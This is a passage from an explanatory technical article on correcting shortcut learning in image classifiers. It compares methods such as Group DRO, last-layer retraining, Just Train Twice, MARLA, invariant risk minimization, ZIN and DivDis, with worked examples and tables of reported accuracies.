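The researchers also have a stake in the outcome. Bender was the lead developer of counterfactual distillation, and both of them co-wrote the 2025 paper on it. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, since they searched extensively for good settings for the two ClArC methods, mostly used default settings for their own method, and published that method's failure. But a comparison by people who developed none of the methods would be more convincing.

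The method had another advantage because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data instead of a human expert. Four altered pictures were generated for each of the 1,000 images, so the method had up to 4,000 answers from an unbiased teacher, while the other methods had 1,000 group labels.

### Why last-layer retraining did so much worse

Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 92.9%, but on the symmetric squares it reached only 4.8%. Delzer and Bender point out that earlier tests usually had hundreds of examples in the minority groups. CelebA has 1,387 blond men in its training set. Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land in its training set, but its validation set, which splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds, provides more than 100 others for retraining the last layer. The squares provided eight examples per group, all of which the network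 had already seen.

Delzer and Bender reused training images because holding some back would have left the original network with even fewer counterexamples. They acknowledge that this probably hurt the method. In most tasks, the network already classified all 32 balanced images correctly before the correction, so its loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. The follicle data had 93 training images in the smallest group, and the network classified only 81.6% of the balanced set correctly before retraining. Retraining raised its worst-group accuracy on this data from 48.1% to 70.8%.

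Delzer and Bender also continued training the existing last layer, while Kirichenko and colleagues replaced it with a new one. A new layer would not have started with a loss near zero, though it might still have learned to recognise the 32 memorised images. Delzer and Bender's networks started from random weights, without the ImageNet training that helped so much on Waterbirds. They also applied Group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers would normally use it from the start of training.

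The paper suggests that the last layer may be the wrong place to correct a simple shortcut such as brightness. Its results count against this explanation for the squares, because its version of counterfactual distillation also retrained only the last layer and reached 88.3%. The network's features were evidently good enough, and the 32 real images fell short because they were fewer and less varied than the generated ones.

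### Labels and settings chosen by luck

Every method in the comparison except counterfactual distillation needs someone to label which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels with SpRAy, which groups images by their attribution maps. It worked almost perfectly for the squares. For the symmetric smiling task, only 20% of the 30 images it assigned to one minority group belonged there. For blond hair, it produced no usable labels and often grouped the faces by background colour instead of gender. In the cancer images, it picked up a black bar across a few pictures instead of the colour cast.

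Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers drew most of the boundaries by hand. They already knew which shortcut they were looking for, and doubt that someone who didn't could have repeated their results.

Worse labels usually led to worse corrections. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy on the symmetric smiling task fell from 32.6% to 12.6%, but Group DRO's rose from 4.8% to 40.8%. Since incorrect labels are unlikely to be better than correct ones, the rise suggests that chance had a large effect on the results.

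Much of that chance comes from choosing settings with only two validation images per minority group. A classifier that is right on half of all huskies in snow has a 25% chance of getting both validation huskies right. If developers try 20 settings of that quality, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. Yet a classifier that is right on 90% of huskies in snow has a 19% chance of getting at least one of the two wrong.

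This particularly affects methods with many settings. Small adjustments changed RR-ClArC's results sharply, and the best settings for one dataset did not carry over to another. On the follicles, choosing P-ClArC's settings by validation score gave an average group accuracy of 76.6%, while a different way of calculating the shortcut's direction would have given 81.1%. Sagawa and colleagues warned in 2019 that their balanced validation set made tuning easier than it would be in practice.

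### What each correction costs

The methods require different kinds of work from people as well as different amounts of computing.

| Method | Labels needed | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group of every training and validation example | Under 5% more per pass than ordinary training, but often several hundred passes in the 2026 study |
| Last-layer retraining | Groups for a small balanced set | Minutes, with one setting to tune |
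| P-ClArC | Shortcut labels for a representative sample | One or two minutes per run, repeated for many settings |
| RR-ClArC | Shortcut labels for a representative sample | 10% to 100% more per pass, sometimes over 200 passes, repeated for many settings |
| Counterfactual distillation | A teacher's judgement of each generated image | The most expensive, since it requires a diffusion model and thousands of edited images |

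If an expert can collect another hundred real counterexamples, that is probably a better use of their time than labelling thousands of generated ones. Some could be used to retrain the last layer, and others could go into a validation set large enough to test whether the correction worked.

Correction can also lower average accuracy on data like the training set. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining reduced it from 98.1% to 94.2%, which tripled the error rate. This is expected, because the background helps identify the bird when 95% of birds are in their usual surroundings.

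Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common counterexamples will be when the classifier is in use. Suppose correction lowers accuracy on ordinary cases from 99% to 94% and raises it on counterexamples from 75% to 93%. These figures are invented, but their averages are close to those for Waterbirds when 5% of cases are counterexamples. The corrected classifier has the higher average accuracy only if counterexamples make up more than 0.05/(0.05 + 0.18), or about 22%, of cases. If an error on a counterexample does ten times as much harm as any other error, as missing an untreated collapsed lung might, the threshold falls to about 2.7%.

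## What can be done when the shortcut is unknown or has no counterexamples?

Most of the correction methods described so far need someone to label which photographs contain snow, which nobody will do without suspecting that the model relies on snow. If the training photographs include some huskies in snow, a method can search for them without knowing what they have in common. If they include none, the labels fit the snow rule and the animal rule equally well, so developers need other information, such as unlabelled photographs and a person's answer to a well-chosen question.

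### Training twice

A model that relies on snow misclassifies the counterexamples, so its errors can reveal them. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, built a method on this idea:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early, and list the training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a new model on the same data, counting each listed example several times.

In the collection of 1,000 photographs, snow matches the label for all but 20. A model that uses only snow gets those 20 wrong, so they can be found from its errors without anyone identifying snow as the shortcut. Counting each of them 49 times gives them a total weight of 980, the same as the other 980 photographs, and snow no longer predicts the label.

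Stopping early matters because a network that has memorised the exceptions makes no errors, which leaves the list empty. On Waterbirds, the method worked best when the first model made 40 to 60 passes through the data.

Real lists also contain other examples. On Waterbirds, the list included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the list. The published figures imply that about 27% were landbirds over water and 53% were waterbirds over water, whose background matches their label. Liu and colleagues suggest that this last group appears because waterbirds are rare in the data. Removing this group from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's benefit comes from correcting for a rare label.

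The table gives worst-group accuracy. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which comments that mention certain groups of people are more likely to be labelled toxic.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice, tuned by worst group | Just Train Twice, tuned by average | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 62.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 40.6% | 88.9% |
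| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | Not reported | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | Not reported | 69.9% |

On average, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example. But the method requires choosing when to stop training the first model and how much to weight its errors. Liu and colleagues chose both by measuring worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA fell below that of ordinary training.

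On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images worked as well as the full set, so a small labelled set can be enough, but someone still has to know which property to label. Just Train Twice greatly reduces the labelling needed for a known shortcut, but its good results don't show that it can correct an unknown one.

### Tuning without group labels

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called MARLA that also learns from a model's errors. It starts with an ordinarily trained network and the fifth of the training data that the developers held back. If the network gives an example's correct label a probability of *p*, MARLA weights that example in proportion to exp(*γ*(1 − *p*)). With *γ* = 4, a husky in snow with *p* = 0.05 counts about 41 times as much as a photograph with *p* = 0.98.

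MARLA then finds the few directions in the network's features along which the weighted examples vary most. It learns a correction that can use only those directions:

new scores = old scores + *A*ᵀ*V*ᵀ*z*.

*z* is the list of features for a photograph, *V* contains the chosen directions, and *A* is the only part that training changes. This restriction is meant to prevent changes unrelated to the errors. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.1% with the restriction and 82.0% when training could change the whole last layer.

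MARLA can be trained and tuned without group labels. In one set of tests, Gourabathina and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on the worst class, such as "waterbird" or "landbird", which requires only the ordinary labels. The next table gives worst-group accuracy in those tests. GRACE contains records of patients with acute heart disease, and MIMIC-IV contains intensive-care records.

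| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 90.1% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 82.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 65.1% | 69.7% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 60.4% | 75.3% |
| GRACE | 93.3% | 67.2% | 94.2% |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1% | 72.1% | 78.2% |

MARLA had the best result on five of the seven datasets and came within a point of the best on the other two. On GRACE, its lead over ordinary training is smaller than the variation between runs. Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training on four datasets, which supports Liu's warning about tuning.

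The Waterbirds result probably overstates what MARLA can do without information about groups. The tests use the standard validation set, in which half of each kind of bird has the unusual background. A network that relies on the background therefore scores badly on at least one class, so tuning by the worst class's score discourages the shortcut. Developers whose validation photographs have the same bias as their training photographs would not get this help. The other methods in the comparison had the same advantage, though, so it doesn't explain MARLA's lead over them.

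MARLA also assumes that the held-back data contain the failures it has to correct. If the network's features lack information about the animal, MARLA can't recover it.

Knowing some of the groups isn't always enough. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that there is always some group such that, if Group DRO leaves it out, either ordinary training already does as well as possible on the remaining groups, or Group DRO can produce a model that does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. A hospital that uses Group DRO to protect the groups it knows about could therefore harm patients in a group it hasn't identified.

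### Comparing environments

Photographs from several places may also help developers identify a shortcut. If snow is strongly associated with wolves in one country but only weakly in another, that association depends on the circumstances, while the animal's shape should indicate a wolf in both. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a training method, usually called IRM, in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They call each source of data an environment, and point out that shuffling all the data together, as is usually done, destroys the information about which associations are stable across environments.

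IRM looks for features for which the same classifier is the best one in every environment. Its practical version chooses a model *Φ* that minimises

Σₑ [*R*ₑ(*Φ*) + *λ*‖∇_w *R*ₑ(*wΦ*)‖²], with the gradient taken at *w* = 1.

*R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*. The number *w* multiplies all the model's scores and stays fixed at 1. If a slightly different *w* would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient there isn't zero, and the objective adds a penalty. The constant *λ* sets how much the penalty counts.

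Suppose the background matches the label (snow for wolves, bare ground for huskies) in 90% of photographs from one environment and 60% from another. The animal's shape, which is sometimes hard to make out, matches the label in 70% of photographs from both. Each environment has the same number of photographs, and half of them show wolves.

In the pooled data, snow predicts the species correctly 75% of the time and shape 70%. If the two are independent within each species, ordinary training gives snow more weight. For a husky-shaped animal in snow, the snow gives odds of 3 to 1 for "wolf" and the shape gives odds of 7 to 3 for "husky", so the model labels it a wolf.

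For a rule that uses one feature and always has the same confidence *c*, the gradient works out as

ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)) × (*c* − *p*),

where *p* is how often the feature is right in that environment. The penalty is therefore zero if the rule's confidence equals its accuracy in both places. The table compares the best snow rule for the pooled data with the best shape rule.

| Rule | Confidence | Gradient where snow is 90% reliable | Gradient where snow is 60% reliable | Total loss | Total penalty before multiplying by *λ* |
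|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 75% | −0.165 | 0.165 | 1.125 | 0.054 |
| Shape | 70% | 0 | 0 | 1.222 | 0 |

The snow rule is underconfident in one environment and overconfident in the other, and no single confidence level is right for both. Ordinary training selects it because its loss is lower. When *λ* is above about 2.4, the shape rule has a lower total than any rule based only on snow.

Colored MNIST, the test with coloured digits, follows the same design. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version, the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in both training and test data. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reports test accuracy of 14.5% for ordinary training, 66.4% for IRM and 72.1% for a model trained on shape alone.

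### Does IRM work outside its own example?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, using 45,900 networks. Both researchers had helped write the IRM paper. When every method used good networks and was tuned with equal effort, none beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. On Terra Incognita, a set of wild animal photos from cameras in different places, IRM scored 47.9% and ordinary training 47.2%.

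Even on Colored MNIST, IRM had no advantage when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using held-back data from the training environments. Averaged over tests in which each environment in turn was the new one, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0%. When they chose settings using data from the new environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training scored 58.5%. IRM could therefore learn to ignore colour, but they couldn't tell from the training environments which settings would make it do so. Developers face the same problem with Just Train Twice.

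This is stronger evidence against IRM as a general remedy than against IRM as a remedy for shortcuts. In most of the seven datasets, the environments differ in image style, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note probably has little to do with the correct label. Only Colored MNIST was designed around an association that changes between environments.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives another reason for doubt, this time from theory. It considers data in which some features always relate to the label in the same way, while others relate to it differently in each environment. In a linear model with unlimited data, IRM finds the right classifier if there are more environments than changing features. With fewer environments, it relies on the changing features. If describing a landscape takes 50 numbers, developers would need photographs from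 at least 51 environments. Colored MNIST has two environments and only one changing feature, colour, which may be why IRM can work there.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a classifier can nearly minimise IRM's objective and give nearly the same answers as the right classifier on the training environments, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model in a sufficiently different environment. Its accuracy is close to zero where the changing associations are reversed. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not how often training produces it.

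Other experiments give mixed results. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used coloured digits in which each label had two colours, mixed 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training, even though removing the colour solved the problem completely.

Researchers are still developing invariant risk minimization (IRM), for example in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025). In a 2026 comparison, Gourabathina and colleagues tested IRM in cases where developers know only one of the relevant properties of the people in the data. IRM raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 71.4% on CheXpert's X-rays, where race was the known property, but lowered it from 91.1% to 44.8% on GRACE, where age was the known property. Before relying on IRM, a developer would need some way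 to tell whether it will help or harm in their case.

### Why pooled photographs don't reveal their environments

Lin and colleagues proved that if nobody recorded where the photographs came from, letting an algorithm divide them into environments can't work without some further assumption or information. Their example has two features, which can stand for shape and snow, and two environments of equal size.

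| | Shape right, environment A | Shape right, environment B | Snow right, environment A | Snow right, environment B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is stable | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Snow is stable | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

In both rows, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time overall and snow 85%, and each combination of shape, snow and label is as common in one row as in the other. So the pooled photographs are the same, but a learner should rely on shape in one case and on snow in the other. Lin and colleagues also proved more generally that any such pooled data could have come from another process with different stable features.

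They tested this by making a version of Colored MNIST with the roles reversed, so that colour is the stable feature and shape the unreliable one. EIIL infers the environments from a first model's errors, and Learning from Failure gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. The table gives accuracy on the test images.

| Method | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
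|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM, which received the true environments, did well on both. EIIL works when the first model relies on the shortcut, but if that model relies on the intended feature, EIIL trains the new model to avoid that feature. Lin and colleagues point out that Just Train Twice makes the same kind of assumption about its first model. The assumption is often reasonable, since shortcuts tend to be easy to learn, but it can't be confirmed from the first model's errors.

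Partial information about each example's source, such as its time or location, can help. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses this information to divide the examples into environments. It searches for the division that makes an IRM-style penalty as large as possible, then trains a model to keep that penalty small. In their experiments, ZIN did about as well as IRM with the true environments, provided that the information was informative enough. This is a good reason to keep the date, place and camera with each wolf photograph, even if nobody yet knows which will matter.

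### Keeping both rules and asking one question

If the training set has no counterexamples, the snow rule makes no errors on it, so neither upweighting errors nor searching among them can help. A developer can instead train several classifiers that fit the labelled photographs in different ways, and then find out which one is right.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, did this with one network that has several final layers, each acting as a separate classifier. Their method, DivDis, also needs unlabelled photographs from the place where the system will be used. Training rewards each classifier for getting the labelled photographs right and for giving answers on the unlabelled ones that are statistically independent of the other classifiers' answers. The total to minimise is

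Σᵢ *L*(*f*ᵢ) + *λ*₁ Σ_(i≠j) *I*(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) + *λ*₂ Σᵢ *D*(*f*ᵢ).

*L* is the ordinary loss on the labelled photographs. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one classifier's answer reveals about another's. *D* penalises a classifier whose proportions of "wolf" and "husky" answers are far from what the developers expect, to keep it from answering "wolf" to every unlabelled photograph.

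Training for disagreement alone would not be enough. A classifier that answers "wolf" for snow and one that answers "husky" for snow always disagree, but both use only snow. If the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers from all four groups, the mutual information of these two classifiers is ln 2, or 0.69, the same as for two identical snow classifiers. A snow classifier and an animal classifier have a mutual information of zero, because knowing one's answer doesn't help predict the other's.

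The next table shows invented outputs for four unlabelled photographs. It includes group names to help the reader, but neither the network nor the developers have them at this point.

| Photograph | P(wolf), animal classifier | P(wolf), snow classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, snow | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Husky, no snow | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Husky, snow | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Wolf, no snow | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

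In DivDis, a person labels the photograph on which the two classifiers' predictions differ most. Here the person labels it a husky, so the developers keep the animal classifier and discard the snow classifier. Labelling the wolf in snow would not have helped them choose, because both classifiers get it right. If 5% of the unlabelled photographs are counterexamples, a person picking photographs at random would have to label 20 on average to find one.

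Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds whose labelled training images contained no counterexamples. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% with two classifiers and 16 labelled queries. Two networks trained separately with ordinary training reached 34.8% when combined. Using the same kind of queries to choose between them gave only 36.0%, because both had learned the background.

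Another test of DivDis used Shah and colleagues' images, which show a digit in one half and a car or truck in the other. When the digit always matched the vehicle in the training images, ordinary training, Group DRO and Just Train Twice did no better than chance on new combinations, while DivDis was right more than 75% of the time. One labelled query was enough to pick the classifier that used the vehicle. A person could also have picked it without a new label, because attribution maps showed which classifier used the digit and which used the vehicle.

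The company Aligned AI demonstrated a similar idea, which it calls concept extrapolation, by recreating the tank legend. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman fine-tuned a CLIP model on bright pictures of tanks and dark pictures of empty forest. The model separated the training pictures perfectly but failed on unlabelled pictures in which brightness was a less reliable guide. Their algorithm used those unlabelled pictures to find another classifier that also fitted the training labels. The two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show which one recognised tanks. The paper gives no accuracy figures or technical details, so the DivDis experiments are much better evidence that this approach works.

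### When more than two rules fit

DivDis needs counterexamples among its unlabelled photographs, but nobody has to identify them in advance. In the Waterbirds test, they came from the evenly split validation set. If only 10% of the unlabelled photographs were counterexamples, the animal and snow classifiers would agree on the other 90%, and their mutual information would be 0.37 instead of zero. Training might then produce a different pair that is more independent but less useful. If there were no counterexamples, developers would have to collect or generate some, as counterfactual distillation does.

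One answer may not be enough to identify the right rule. Learning that a husky in snow is a husky eliminates two of the four rules that fit the original wolf photographs, "snow" and "shape or snow". The rule "shape and snow" still fits, but it labels a wolf on grass as a husky, so the developers also need to ask about a wolf on grass.

Developers need more labels to rule out a second shortcut. If every wolf photograph also had a watermark and no husky photograph did, shape, snow and watermark could combine in eight ways. The training photographs would include only two of these combinations, leaving 2⁶ = 64 rules that fit. Six labels, one for each missing combination, would identify the right rule, but only if the developers had kept it as a candidate. DivDis normally trains two classifiers. If one learns snow and the other learns the watermark, neither will recognise wolves, however many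 labels the developers request.

More classifiers can cover more possibilities. In a simple problem with points on a plane, 20 classifiers covered the range of straight boundaries that fitted the labels. Photographs allow far more variety, and results on CelebA suggest this may be a difficulty. When tuned with group labels, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of only 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice. When tuned by average accuracy, DivDis still scored 55.0%, while Just Train Twice fell to 40.6%. DivDis therefore depends less on group labels for tuning, but it doesn't always find a good classifier.

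### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain, which means declining to answer and passing the case to a person. The simplest method is to abstain when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. Other methods measure how far a photograph's features are from those of the training photographs, and abstain when the distance is large. Both approaches work best on inputs whose features are unlike those of the training photographs, such as a picture of a teapot.

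A husky in snow may not look unusual, because the training images include many huskies and plenty of snow, and only the combination is new. In the logistic regression with a snow feature of size 3 and a shape feature of size 1, a wolf in snow has the features (3, 1), a husky without snow (−3, −1) and a husky in snow (3, −1). The husky in snow is 2 units from the training wolves, while the two training groups are 6.3 units apart. If the network's features contain even less information about shape, the husky in snow is even closer to the wolves. An ordinary wolf photographed from an odd angle could look more unusual than the husky.

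Confidence is also an unreliable way to detect the mistake. Once the logistic regression classifies its training photographs with 99.9% confidence, it labels the husky in snow a wolf with 99.6% confidence. Real photographs vary, so it would classify many of them correctly with less confidence than that.

Abstention can therefore lower the average error rate while leaving the worst errors in place. Suppose that among 1,000 photographs, a classifier makes 20 low-confidence errors on blurred pictures and 50 high-confidence errors on huskies in snow. If it declines to label the 100 photographs with the lowest confidence, including the 20 blurred ones it gets wrong, its error rate falls from 7% to 5.6% on the rest, but it still labels all 50 huskies as wolves.

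Disagreement between classifiers is a better warning if they use different features. A system could keep both the animal classifier and the snow classifier and answer only when they agree. It would then decline to classify every husky in snow and every wolf on grass, or 5% of cases if that is how common counterexamples are. Two ordinarily trained networks are less useful for this because, if both have learned to rely on snow, both will label the husky a wolf.
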